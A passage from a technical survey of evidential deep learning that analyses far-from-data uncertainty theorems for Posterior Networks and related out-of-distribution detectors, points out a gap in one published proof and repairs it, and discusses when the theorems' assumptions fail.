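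All training images, typical or odd, would then have the same evidence. Twice as many images would double the budget, but the encoder could also fill twice the volume, so the evidence for each image would still be 100,000. Real encoders and radial flows are less flexible, so evidence will still vary between training images, partly because of the network's limits and partly because of the data.

The budget still forces the density to be low in most of the latent space, which the loss alone does not do. Shen and colleagues observed the effect on two-dimensional data from three Gaussian clusters. The Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network assigned high uncertainty away from the clusters with both the Bayesian loss and the squared error. Belief Matching, a plain evidential model with an equivalent Bayesian loss, failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar regions with either loss.

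On photographs, the density gave no clear advantage over Belief Matching. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the encoder, which can place unfamiliar images among familiar ones.

The four critical papers differ in how directly they deal with density-based heads.

| Work | Treatment of the Posterior Network's loss | Density constraint in the theory | Density-based models in the experiments |
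|---|---|---|---|
| Bengs and colleagues, 2022 | analyses essentially the same loss | no | no, only simulated labels |
| Bengs and colleagues, 2023 | cites it as an example | no | no experiments |
| Jürgens and colleagues | includes it in a general class | no | no, only small plain heads |
| Shen and colleagues | derives its optimum | no | yes |

None of the theorems therefore describes what a trained Posterior Network does at a given input, but they show that the loss does not reward the network for matching its evidence to the amount of data.

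### Is a correct ranking enough?

Jürgens and colleagues offer an explanation for the good test results of evidential models. To detect OOD inputs, a model only has to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, whatever the scale. They suggest that the uncertainty scores may work as density estimates in feature space, but call for more research. Shen and colleagues similarly compare evidential models to energy-based detectors, which train a network to produce a high total output for familiar inputs and a low one for others.

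This defence works for the AUROC and for a user who sets a threshold on held-out familiar data. It doesn't work for the mean prediction, which depends on the scale of the evidence. Suppose a ten-class model gives a familiar image 100 times as much evidence as an unfamiliar one. If the two amounts are 100 and 1, the vacuity is 0.09 for the familiar image and 0.91 for the unfamiliar one. If they are 100,000 and 1,000, the vacuities are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the model makes a confident prediction for both.

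The loss also doesn't guarantee the ranking, because training never evaluates the loss on unfamiliar inputs. The ranking can even depend on which score is computed from the Dirichlet distribution. In Shen and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, a Natural Posterior Network reached an AUROC of 67.0% with differential entropy but only 17.8% with mutual information, which means that mutual information ranked most pairs of familiar and OOD images in the wrong order.

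### Does a Bayesian derivation justify the loss?

Charpentier and colleagues derived their loss from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's 2016 general framework for updating beliefs. There, the updated belief minimizes the expected loss on the data plus the divergence from the prior. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, the result is exactly Bayes' rule. The divergence from a flat Dirichlet prior equals the negative entropy plus a constant, so the divergence term gives the loss its entropy bonus. With λ = 1, the Posterior Network's loss is also the standard objective of variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior by optimization.

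The derivation is sound, but it describes an update on one label. With λ = 1, the optimum for an unambiguous input has one pseudo-observation. In a ten-class problem, the parameters are then 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, so the correct class gets a probability of only 2/11, or 18%. Setting λ to 10⁻⁵ is equivalent to counting that label 100,000 times, which raises the probability to 99.99%.

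Bengs and colleagues explain that the framework may need a weight such as λ when the loss is not a log-probability, because the scale of the loss is then arbitrary. Cross-entropy is a log-probability, so that reason doesn't apply here, and the small λ is a practical choice to allow confident predictions. A Bayesian justification for the amount of evidence would need a model of how much each training example reveals about other inputs. The factor N · p(z) in the Posterior Network is an attempt at such a model, but it doesn't follow from the Bayesian derivation of the loss.

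### Learning uncertainty from several models

The impossibility argument applies to losses that compare a distribution with single labels. Shen and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply if the training target is itself a distribution. Their method, Bootstrap Distillation, first trains 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data. A single evidential network then learns to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the other evidential models tested.

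This resembles the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, but uses subsets of one data set instead of new data sets. The subsets overlap heavily, so the predictions of models trained on them vary less. For a simple average, such as the share of heads in a series of tosses, the standard deviation across 80% subsets is half that across independent full-size data sets. A user who wanted the absolute uncertainty would have to correct for this.

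In the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the distilled network reached an AUROC of 97.2% using mutual information, compared with 94.4% for the Posterior Network and 97.5% for Belief Matching. The method's advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100. The distilled network still makes predictions in a single pass, but the method requires training 100 classifiers first. The network also learns the spread only at training inputs, so its loss does not determine the uncertainty it gives to inputs far from them.

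## What has been proved about inputs far from the training data?

Charpentier and colleagues proved that the Natural Posterior Network's evidence tends to zero as almost any input is scaled up without limit. The published proof has a gap, but a short argument closes it. The theorem gives no distance beyond which the evidence must be small, but for some types of density one can calculate such a distance in the latent space.

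### The far-from-data theorem

Theorem 1 of Charpentier and colleagues assumes an encoder f with ReLU activations, so that f(x) = Vx + a in each of finitely many regions. The matrix V has H rows, one per latent dimension, and D columns, one per number in the input. The theorem has two further conditions:

- In every region, the rows of V are linearly independent, so no row is a weighted sum of the others.
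- The density p(z) has bounded derivatives, so its slope never exceeds some limit L.

Under these conditions, for almost every input x,

p(f(δx)) → 0 as δ → ∞.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the input space, like a line in a plane. The evidence is B · p(z), where B is the fixed certainty budget, so it also tends to zero.

The statement does not involve the training data, and it holds for an untrained network too. It covers inputs far from the data because any finite data set lies within some distance of the origin, and the input is beyond that distance once δ is large enough. Charpentier and colleagues rescale their inputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so in their experiments the origin is the average training input.

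### The proof, step by step

The proof first applies the ray lemma, by which the scaled input eventually stays in a single region. Beyond some δ*, the latent code is therefore

z(δ) = δ · Vx + a.

Next, the code has to move infinitely far from the origin. It does if Vx is not zero, because it then travels along a straight line at constant speed. Charpentier and colleagues write that Vx cannot be zero, because x is not zero and the rows of V are independent. This is wrong whenever the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, the matrix V = (1, 0) has a single, independent row, but it maps the input (0, 1) to zero. With 3,072 input numbers and 16 latent dimensions, V maps a subspace of 3,056 dimensions to zero.

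The mistake is harmless because that subspace has zero volume. There are finitely many regions, so the exceptions from all of them together also have zero volume, and the theorem allows for them by saying "almost every". The same reasoning works for any non-zero V, so this step only requires V to be non-zero in each region where a ray can end, which is a much weaker condition than independent rows.

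The third step shows that the density tends to zero along the line. Charpentier and colleagues treat the density on the line as a function of δ alone. They argue that its integral over the half-line must be finite, because the density integrates to 1 over the whole latent space. They then apply a lemma from Dix (2013). *Existence of the limit at infinity for a function that is integrable* proves that a function on the half-line tends to zero if it has a finite integral and a bounded derivative.

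The lemma fails without the bounded derivative. One counterexample is a function that is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 at each of the points 2, 3, 4 and so on, where the spike at n has a base of width 2/n². The areas of the spikes add up to about 0.64, but the function keeps returning to 1. The sides of the spike at n have steepness n², which grows without limit, so requiring a bounded derivative excludes this function.

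Last, the evidence n determines the weight of the decoder's output χ relative to the prior averages χ₀. As n tends to zero, the prediction should approach χ₀. For classification it does, because χ consists of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The prediction then approaches 1/K for each of K classes.

For real-valued targets, the prediction may not return to the prior even if the evidence n vanishes. The decoder is linear, so its predicted mean can grow in proportion to δ. When it does, the product n · χ vanishes only if n shrinks faster than 1/δ. For example, if the evidence is 50,000/δ and the decoder's mean is 0.01δ, their product is always 500. With one prior observation at a mean of 0, the combined mean then tends to 500 instead of 0. The predicted variance also grows, so the prediction is still uncertain, but it does not return to the prior. Charpentier and colleagues say that the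 prediction returns to the prior for all target types, but they don't address this case. The problem doesn't arise with the radial flows used in many of their models, because the density falls much faster than 1/δ.

### A gap in the proof

The third step assumes that a density with a finite integral over the whole space also has a finite integral along every half-line. This is true in one dimension but not in two or more. Take a latent space with coordinates x and y, and the density

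p(x, y) = max(0, 1/x − |y|) for x ≥ 1,

which is zero for x < 1. This is a ridge along the x-axis that becomes lower and narrower with distance. At a given x, its cross-section is a triangle with height 1/x and base 2/x, so the area of the cross-section is 1/x². The total mass is the integral of 1/x² from 1 to infinity, which is 1. But on the x-axis the density is 1/x, and the integral of 1/x is infinite.

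The ridge jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so its slope is unbounded there. Adding a ramp, max(0, x − |y|) for x between 0 and 1, removes the jump. This raises the total mass to 4/3, so the density must be divided by 4/3 to be valid again. Far out, the new density is 3/4 of the original.

The ridge contradicts a step of the proof but not the theorem, since 1/x still tends to zero. When the rows of V are independent, the original argument works for almost every input. In a given final region, all rays lead to half-lines that start from the same point a. Splitting the total mass by direction around a shows that the density has a finite integral along almost every such half-line. Independence then ensures that the exceptional directions correspond to a set of inputs with zero volume. In the ridge example, only inputs whose codes move exactly parallel to the x-axis can have an infinite integral.

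The published proof does not make this argument, and later work has reused the proof without correcting it. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) presents a model that predicts how single cells respond when genes are knocked out. Its appendix repeats the theorem and the first half of the proof, including the mistaken reason why Vx cannot be zero. It then applies the theorem to this model on the grounds that the architecture meets the conditions.

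### Closing the gap

A simpler repair avoids half-lines altogether. It shows that any density with a bounded slope must vanish at infinity in every direction.

Suppose the density did not fall to zero far from the origin. Then for some ε > 0 there would be codes z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, ever farther from the origin, each with a density of at least ε. The slope of the density is at most L, so the density would be at least ε/2 everywhere within a distance of ε/(2L) from each code. The ball of that radius around each code would therefore have a mass of at least ε/2 times its volume, which is the same for every ball. Since the codes go off to infinity, we could choose infinitely many whose balls do not overlap. Their total mass would be infinite, which is impossible because the total mass of the density is 1.

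Combined with the first two steps, this proves the theorem under the assumption that V is non-zero, instead of the assumption that the rows are independent. The code can take any path, as long as its distance from the origin grows without limit. The argument also applies to the original Posterior Network, which has one density per class, and to an ensemble, because a finite sum of amounts of evidence that each tend to zero also tends to zero.

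The bound on the slope is essential. Consider a density that equals 1 wherever x ≥ 1 and |y| < 1/(2x²), and 0 elsewhere. Its total mass is also 1, but it stays at 1 along the x-axis for all x ≥ 1. If V maps every input onto the x-axis, half of all rays end up in this strip, and the evidence then stays constant however far they extend.

For densities with unbounded derivatives, Charpentier and colleagues give a weaker conclusion, a limit "in density", which *The asymptotic behavior of integrable functions* (2013) describes. The function can return to high values, as long as it does so on a vanishing share of the half-line. The spikes of width 2/n² have such a limit. This weaker version of the theorem does need something like independent rows, because it fails for the strip example when V maps everything onto one axis.

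### Why the theorem gives no rate

A limit does not establish how far out an input must be before the evidence becomes small. With a budget of 50,000, the evidence on the crest of the ridge at distance x is 50,000/x. It is still 50 at a distance of 1,000 and falls to 1 only at 50,000. In a ten-class problem, evidence of 50 gives a vacuity of 0.17, so the network would make a confident prediction at a distance of 1,000.

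How many inputs this affects depends on V. If V maps all inputs onto the x-axis, half of all rays can follow the crest. The repaired theorem still applies because this V is not zero, but its rows are not independent. With independent rows, only an exceptional set of rays follows the crest forever, but many others stay on the ridge for a long way. A code that leaves the origin at a small angle θ to the axis, in radians, stays on the ridge until x is about 1/√θ. At an angle of one millionth of a radian, it leaves at a distance of about 1,000. So at any distance, a set of rays with non-zero volume still has evidence, although such rays become rarer as the distance grows.

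A ridge can fall even more slowly in a larger latent space. In 16 dimensions, its height can be proportional to x^(−1/15) while the total mass stays finite. At a distance of one million, the crest would still be 40% as high as at a distance of 1. The conditions of the theorem allow this shape, though nothing suggests that a trained flow would have exactly this form.

The encoder adds two more unknowns. One is δ*, the scale at which the ray enters its last region. Before that point the code can move in any direction, even into the densest part of the latent space, so the evidence can rise before it falls. The other is the speed at which the code moves, which is the length of Vx. Suppose V projects a 3,072-dimensional input onto six perpendicular directions. A random change to the input then moves the code only about √(6/3,072), or 4%, as far as it moves the input. The speed can be arbitrarily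 low for inputs close to the subspace that V maps to zero.

Charpentier and colleagues take the Natural Posterior Network's almost perfect scores in out-of-domain tests to confirm the theorem. A test that multiplies an image by 255 samples each ray at a single finite distance. The theorem does not cover δ = 255, so a poor score would not have contradicted it. The scores are useful evidence about the trained networks.

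### Densities that fall at a known speed

Charpentier and colleagues prove the limit for two common types of density without bounding the slope or integrating along a line. The simpler is a mixture of Gaussians. Each Gaussian tends to zero far from its centre, so their weighted sum does too.

The other type is a radial flow with parameters a and b, which moves a code at distance r from the flow's centre by |b| · r/(a + r). This shift is always less than |b|, so if the code z goes to infinity, its image T(z) does too. The base density at T(z) then tends to zero and the Jacobian determinant that multiplies it tends to 1, so their product, the density at z, tends to zero. The same reasoning applies to each further flow in a chain.

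This proof also shows how fast the density falls, though the paper does not say so. If the shifts of a Posterior Network's six flows add up to at most 12, a code at a distance of 20 from the origin lands at least 8 from the centre of the base Gaussian. The base density there is at most e^(−32) (about 10⁻¹⁴) times its peak. The determinants change this by a factor that approaches 1 as the distance grows.

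The table compares the ridge with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. Both have a budget of 50,000, and the vacuity is for ten classes.

| Distance in latent space | Ridge: evidence | Ridge: vacuity | Gaussian: evidence | Gaussian: vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.02 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.17 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.91 | practically 0 | 1 |

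With radial flows or Gaussians, one can therefore use the fitted parameters to calculate a safe distance in the latent space. Converting it into a distance in the input space also requires the speed of the code and the scale δ*, which differ from ray to ray. Charpentier and colleagues also tried masked autoregressive flows, but the paper contains no such direct proof for these flows, and their guarantee depends on the bounded slope.

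### A guarantee with an explicit distance

Hein and colleagues proved a stronger kind of result for radial basis function networks. These networks have no encoder. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of bumps, one around each training input x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

The number γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the weights α_kl come from training. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all training inputs, and let A be the largest such sum. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. Theorem 3.2 says that if

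r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then the softmax probability of each of the K classes lies within ε of 1/K.

The proof first bounds the height of every bump at x by exp(−γr²). Two logits can therefore differ by at most A · exp(−γr²), which is at most log(1 + Kε) by the condition on r. The ratio of any two class probabilities is then at most 1 + Kε, so every class probability is within ε of 1/K.

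For example, with ten classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and A = 1,000, every input more than 3.04 from its nearest training input has class probabilities between 9% and 11%. If A were 1,000 times as large, this threshold would rise only to 4.02.

This theorem improves on the far-from-data theorem because it covers every direction, measures distance from the nearest training input instead of the origin, and gives a safe distance that one can compute from the trained weights. Its disadvantage is that it uses distances between raw inputs. Two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in most of their pixels, so bumps narrow enough to make the safe distance short could also make the network uncertain about new images of familiar objects. Hein and colleagues say that proving a similar result for a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

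### The theorems of density-aware evidential deep learning

Yoon and Kim fit Gaussians to the features, use them to compute a log-density rescaled to between 0 and 1, and multiply their density-aware model's logits by the result. They state in Theorem 4.1 that as the average distance from an input to the training inputs tends to infinity, every Dirichlet parameter tends to 1 and the prediction becomes uniform.

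The second half of the proof is sound. As the features move infinitely far from those of the training data, the Gaussian mixture density tends to zero. Beyond some finite distance in feature space, the density is lower than that of any training example, and the model returns exactly the flat distribution.

The first half has to show that an input far from the training inputs also has features far from the training features. Yoon and Kim assume this without proof. Assumption A.1 in their appendix is that if the input distance diverges, the feature distance diverges too. The proof for the Natural Posterior Network uses the ray lemma and the non-zero V for this step.

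Spectral normalization cannot replace the assumption. In the appendix, its role is to ensure that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

This upper bound keeps the features of nearby inputs close together. Theorem 4.1 also needs a lower bound, to keep distant inputs from being mapped to nearby features. An encoder that maps every input to the same point satisfies the upper bound, but the density it gives never falls as inputs move away from the training data.

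For a ReLU encoder, one can replace the assumption with the first two steps of Charpentier and colleagues' proof. If V is not zero in the final region, the features go to infinity along almost every ray, so the Gaussian density goes to zero. This version is slightly weaker than Theorem 4.1 because it allows exceptional rays and covers only scaled inputs, but one can check its condition in a given region.

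### Does uncertainty rise steadily with distance?

Yoon and Kim also claim, in their Theorem 4.4, that the uncertainty of an input is a monotonic function of the average distance between its features and those of the training data. They call this property distance awareness, and the claim covers all distances, not only infinite ones.

The proof assumes that the rescaled density falls steadily as the average feature distance grows (Assumption A.2). This is most of what the theorem is meant to prove, and the assumption fails for simple mixtures. Suppose a feature is a single number and two equally common classes have their centres at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A point at 0, between the classes, has an average distance of about 2.0 from the training data. A point at 2, the centre of a class, has an average distance of about 2.2, because half of the data lies around −2.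 The density at 2 is about 1,500 times the density at 0, even though 2 is farther from the data on average.

Yoon and Kim measure uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, and another step of their proof uses a lemma that this entropy falls as the rescaled density rises. The lemma is true if the logits stay the same, but different inputs have different logits, so uncertainty can't be a function of distance alone. For example, suppose two inputs are at the same average distance and both have a rescaled density of 1. If one has logits of 4 and 0, its probabilities are 98% and 2%. If the other lies on the boundary between the classes, its logits are equal and its probabilities are 50% each.

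### When an encoder preserves distances

Corollary 4.5 extends the claim to distances between inputs, for encoders made of residual blocks. A residual block adds its result to its input, x + g(x), instead of replacing the input. The corollary relies on a 2020 result by Liu and colleagues. If each function g changes distances by a factor of at most α, with α no greater than 1, then an encoder with m blocks satisfies

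(1 − α)^m · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^m · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the lower bound that spectral normalization alone does not provide. It holds because g can cancel at most a share α of the difference between two inputs, so each block preserves at least 1 − α of it. When α is below 1, this bound proves Assumption A.1, which in turn establishes Theorem 4.1's guarantee for inputs far from the training data.

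The bounds on how much the encoder can shrink or stretch distances are often too weak to be useful at ordinary distances. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the encoder could shrink one distance to about a thousandth and stretch another by a factor of 58. One input could then be more than 50,000 times as far from the training data as another and still have no greater feature distance. The bounds therefore do not imply that uncertainty rises steadily with input distance. Normalizing each g to a maximum stretch of 1 would guarantee only α = 1, where the lower bound is zero.

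The lower bound also requires the output to have at least as many dimensions as the input. A positive lower bound means no two inputs have the same features, and a continuous encoder cannot achieve this while reducing the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to a few hundred. Practical residual networks shrink the image between groups of blocks, so the formula does not cover them as a whole. Yoon and Kim used VGG-16, which has no residual blocks, for CIFAR-10, and a network with three convolutional and three dense layers for MNIST. The corollary therefore doesn't apply to the networks behind their published results, although these results may still reflect a benefit of the density.

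### More data instead of more distance

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, proved a theorem about a different limit. Their model resembles the Natural Posterior Network, but they train the density and the classifier separately and use the number of training examples, n, as the budget, so the evidence for class k is n · p(x) · P(k | x).

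Theorem 3.2 of Carlotti and colleagues assumes that the estimated density and class probabilities at a training input approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows. Under this assumption, the Dirichlet distribution at that input narrows to a point at the true class probabilities. Fixed-budget models and the usual evidential loss do not guarantee this. The theorem covers only a fixed input as the amount of data grows, so it does not show what happens far from the data. Carlotti and colleagues leave guarantees for finite samples to future work.

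The two limits have opposite effects on the evidence. If the density is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, evidence falls below 1 at a distance of 3.5 with 1,000 examples and at 5.1 with a million. A distance that counts as far away for a small data set may therefore not be far enough for a large one.

For MNIST, Carlotti and colleagues fit the density to the pixels, so the argument with the balls applies directly in the input space. If the fitted density has a bounded slope, evidence tends to zero in every direction, and proving this requires neither the ray lemma nor a condition on V. For CIFAR-10, they fit Gaussians to 640 features of a classifier, so the guarantee again depends on the encoder. Meinke and Hein (2020) also obtained guarantees for classifiers far from the training data by modelling the inputs, but Rashid and colleagues object that modelling the inputs is harder than classifying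 them.

### A guarantee from an extra class

Rashid and colleagues obtained their own guarantee without fitting a density. The logit of their extra class is

w₁g₁² + … + w_d g_d² + b,

where g₁, …, g_d are the features in the network's last hidden layer and all the weights w are positive. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features themselves, without squares.

Under their Theorem 4, which holds for any kind of network, no ordinary class can have a probability that tends to 1 as an input is scaled up. If the features grow without limit, the squares outgrow every ordinary logit. If the features stay bounded, the extra logit never falls below b, so the extra class's probability can't shrink to 0. That probability may be small, so the theorem does not rule out confidence settling at 99%.

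Theorem 6 is stronger but applies only to ReLU networks. It assumes that no two rows of V are identical, so V is not zero if there are two or more features. Along almost every ray, the features then grow in proportion to the scale t. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to t, while the extra logit grows like t². The probability of the extra class therefore tends to 1.

Suppose the smallest weight of the extra class is 0.1, the longest weight vector of any ordinary class has length 2, and all constants are zero. For a feature vector of length g, the extra logit is at least 0.1g² and each ordinary logit is at most 2g, so the extra class has the highest probability whenever g exceeds 20. As with the Gaussian density, the input distance at which this happens depends on how fast the features grow along each ray.

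This construction is closer to a density than it looks. Multiply the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(−w₁g₁² − … − w_d g_d²). The probability of an ordinary class k with logit z_k becomes

exp(z_k) · G / (e^b + G · Σ_j exp(z_j)), where G = exp(−w₁g₁² − … − w_d g_d²).

G is a Gaussian curve up to a constant factor. The term exp(z_k) · G acts as the evidence for class k, and e^b acts as the prior. The guarantee for inputs far from the training data therefore comes from the same rapid Gaussian decay as in a density-based head.

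However, this Gaussian is centred at zero wherever the features of the training data lie, and its widths come from training on OOD examples. The curve also doesn't have to integrate to 1, so no certainty budget forces low evidence between groups of familiar features. The ordinary classes keep their relative odds, so a class with a logit far above the others still gets nearly all the probability not assigned to the extra class, whereas the Natural Posterior Network's class probabilities return to 1/K.

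## When do the assumptions of the far-from-data theorem fail?

The far-from-data theorem of Charpentier and colleagues covers inputs that can grow without limit, which excludes valid images. Even where inputs can grow, the evidence may stay constant in directions that the encoder ignores, and it can't fall to zero if the encoder keeps its codes within a fixed range. Radial flows and Gaussian mixtures satisfy the theorem's condition on the slope of the density, but some more flexible flows can violate it.

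### Inputs with a limited range

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The largest possible distance between two images, such as one of all 0s and one of all 1s, is √3,072, or about 55. Every valid image therefore lies within 55 of every training image, but the theorem's limit requires inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

Many images cannot be scaled up at all without leaving the valid range. Charpentier and colleagues subtract the average from their inputs, so scaling an image up moves each pixel value away from its average. If even one pixel value is already 0 or 1, any scale δ above 1 takes the image out of range.

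Hein and colleagues note that their overconfidence theorem has the same restriction. For valid images, theory therefore proves neither that a softmax network is overconfident nor that a density-based head gives uncertain predictions. The codes of all valid images form a bounded set, and a continuous, positive density has a minimum above zero on that set. That minimum can still be tiny, since a Gaussian falls to about 10⁻²² of its peak at ten standard deviations. Whether an unfamiliar image gets so little evidence depends on the trained encoder and density.

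Out-of-domain (OODom) tests that multiply images by 255 come closer to the limit because they increase the largest distance from 55 to about 14,000. But a range check that rejects any image containing a value above 1 would also catch these inputs. It would miss only images that were almost completely black, because ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255.

*PRESCRIBE*, the model of how cells respond to changes in gene activity, cites the theorem as proof that evidence falls towards zero for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Its encoder receives a pre-trained vector for each gene. There are finitely many genes and combinations of genes, so real inputs can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and multiplying a gene's vector by 1,000 gives a vector that belongs to no gene. The model's confidence scores correlate with its accuracy, but this doesn't show that the theorem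 applies, because the training loss also trains the model to assign higher confidence to more accurate predictions.

A guarantee that covers a whole neighbourhood of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input suits images better, because the neighbourhood can lie entirely within the valid pixel range. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) certifies low confidence both in such neighbourhoods and far from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) also proves these two properties separately.

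### Directions that the encoder ignores

A ReLU encoder is an affine map f(x) = Vx + a in each region. The null space of V is the set of input changes that V maps to zero. With 3,072 input numbers and 16 latent dimensions, the null space has at least 3,056 dimensions.

In their appendix, Charpentier and colleagues write that independent rows reduce the null space to zero, so that no input feature is "dead". Independent rows do this only if the latent code has as many dimensions as the input. A null space can also exist without a dead feature. For example, V = (1, 1) uses both inputs, but its output doesn't change when one rises by as much as the other falls.

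Suppose the encoder is z = x₁, the density is a standard Gaussian and the certainty budget is 10,000. The table shows the evidence along three directions.

| Scale δ | Direction (1, 0) | Direction (0.01, 1) | Direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,420 | 3,989 | 3,989 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 3,970 | 3,989 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2,420 | 3,989 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 3,989 |

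Along (0, 1) the code is constant, so the evidence stays at 3,989 at every distance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such directions have zero volume. The theorem does hold for nearby directions, but the evidence there becomes small only at a great distance. The evidence falls below 1 once |x₁| exceeds 4.07, so at a distance of 100 from the origin, 2.6% of all directions still have evidence of at least 1.

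An encoder with more inputs can shrink even larger changes. Suppose V has 16 perpendicular rows of length 1. An image of random 0s and 1s and its exact negative are 55 apart, but their codes are only about 4 apart. Two random codes from a 16-dimensional standard Gaussian are typically 5.7 apart. Trained encoders respond more strongly to some patterns than to others, but the example shows how much of an input change can be lost in a small latent space.

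Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, illustrate this by adding strong noise from a null space to an image. The image looks heavily corrupted to a person, but the network's output doesn't change. Their argument is exact for the first layer of a network. They extend it to later layers by adding inputs whose hidden features lie in a null space, but this step is not valid in general, because adding two inputs doesn't add their hidden features.

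For the same reason, a null direction in one region doesn't always give a ray with constant evidence. The encoder z = |x₁| + |x₂| has a null direction in every region, but its evidence tends to zero along every ray. For example, where both inputs are positive, V is (1, 1) and the null direction is (1, −1). Following that direction eventually makes x₂ negative, and z then grows.

V can also be zero in an entire outer region. With z = max(0, x₁), the code stays at 0 for every negative x₁, so the evidence stays at 3,989 along half of all rays. Charpentier and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. If that number is 0.01, the evidence on the negative side falls below 1 once x₁ is below about −407.

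The rows can't be linearly independent if the latent space has more dimensions than the input. This happens with the bike rental data, which have 11 input features, because latent spaces with 16 or 32 dimensions worked better there than one with 4. Charpentier and colleagues defend the independence condition by citing Hein and colleagues, who require only the much weaker condition that no two rows be identical. The repaired theorem can still apply when the rows are dependent, because it requires only a non-zero V.

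### Are ignored features irrelevant?

Charpentier and colleagues argue that a feature the encoder ignores is not informative for the task, so it may be desirable that the feature doesn't affect the uncertainty. In their example, a classifier of object shapes whose latent space contains no information about colour would probably fail to detect a change of colour. They call the resulting definition of OOD task-dependent and consider it a reasonable choice in practice.

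The argument works well for the red cup, because a cup's colour doesn't change its label. It is weaker for features that hardly vary in the training data. Suppose a machine always ran at about 20 °C while engineers collected data for a fault detector. Temperature then carries no information about the training labels, so the encoder may ignore it. If it does, the detector would assign as much evidence at 200 °C as at 20 °C, even though the same measurements could mean something else at the higher temperature.

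Research on the last layer of classifiers also suggests that detectors can use feature directions with no effect on the prediction to identify unfamiliar inputs. *NECO* (2023) describes earlier detectors that use the part of the features in the null space of the last weight matrix. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the idea to directions that change the class scores only slightly.

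A density-based head can use some of these directions because its density covers the whole latent code. With 16 latent dimensions and ten classes, the output of a Natural Posterior Network's linear decoder doesn't change along at least six latent directions, and softmax cancels any change that raises all ten logits equally. The density can respond to all seven, but not to information that the encoder has already discarded.

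Cook and colleagues flagged an input as unfamiliar if only a small share of its feature vector lay outside the null space. Averaged over all 252 ways of splitting CIFAR-10 into five known and five unknown classes, the method beat several standard outlier detectors but not the best ones, which included a nearest-neighbour detector. The tests used features from a larger network trained on all ten classes, so the unknown classes were not entirely new.

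### Encoders with bounded outputs

If the encoder ends in a sigmoid or tanh function, every code lies in a box. A positive, continuous density has a minimum above zero on this box, so the evidence can't tend to zero. Along a typical ray, each coordinate of a tanh code approaches 1 or −1, so the evidence approaches its value at a corner of the box.

That value may be high. Suppose the code is z = tanh(x₁), the training codes have a Gaussian density with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, and the budget is 10,000. As x₁ grows, z tends to 1 and the evidence tends to about 24,200, which is 61% of its peak. As x₁ falls without limit, z tends to −1, which is 19 standard deviations from the mean, and the evidence is practically zero.

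Dividing each code by its length also keeps it bounded. The feature vectors (3, 4) and (3,000, 4,000) both become (0.6, 0.8), so they get the same density. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) presents this normalization as a way to improve OOD detection. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the method fits class means and a shared covariance to the normalized features and scores an input by its distance from the nearest mean. A density-based head that used normalized codes would lose its far-from-data guarantee, even if its results on ordinary images improved.

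The proof that evidence vanishes doesn't apply when the codes are bounded, but the density, and with it the evidence, can still become extremely low. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses the same normalization and adds 10⁻⁵ to each variance. The squared distance in its score therefore can't exceed 400,000, but a Gaussian density at that distance would round to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

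Normalization layers inside the encoder differ in where they get the averages and spreads that they use.

| Layer | Source of the averages and spreads | Are its outputs bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization at test time | fixed values from training | no |
| Batch normalization in training mode | current batch | yes, for a fixed batch size |
| Layer, group or instance normalization | the input itself | yes |
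| Spectral normalization | rescales the weights, not the features | no |

Batch normalization is harmless at test time because it is an affine map with fixed coefficients, so it only changes V and a. Codes that went to infinity still do, unless a learned scale is zero. If a user leaves the layer in training mode, it divides by the standard deviation of the current batch, which an extreme input also increases. In a batch of 64, no coordinate can be more than √63, or about 7.9, standard deviations from the batch mean, so the layer's output stays bounded however extreme the input is.

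Layer normalization subtracts the mean of an input's features and divides by their standard deviation, so a vector of n features has length at most √n before the layer applies a fixed scale and shift. If all information passes through such a layer, later layers receive bounded inputs and produce bounded codes. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) treats this as an advantage because it keeps predictions from growing without limit, but it also removes information about the input's size before it reaches a density-based head.

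Many transformers have a layer normalization after the last block, which bounds the code. Without it, skip connections can carry the input past the other normalization layers, so the features of an image patch can grow with the input. Some image transformers take the code from an extra class token, which starts at the same value for every image. Everything added to that token has passed through a normalization layer, so the code is bounded even without the final normalization. Text inputs can't grow in magnitude, because each token comes from a finite vocabulary.

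### The tails of normalizing flows

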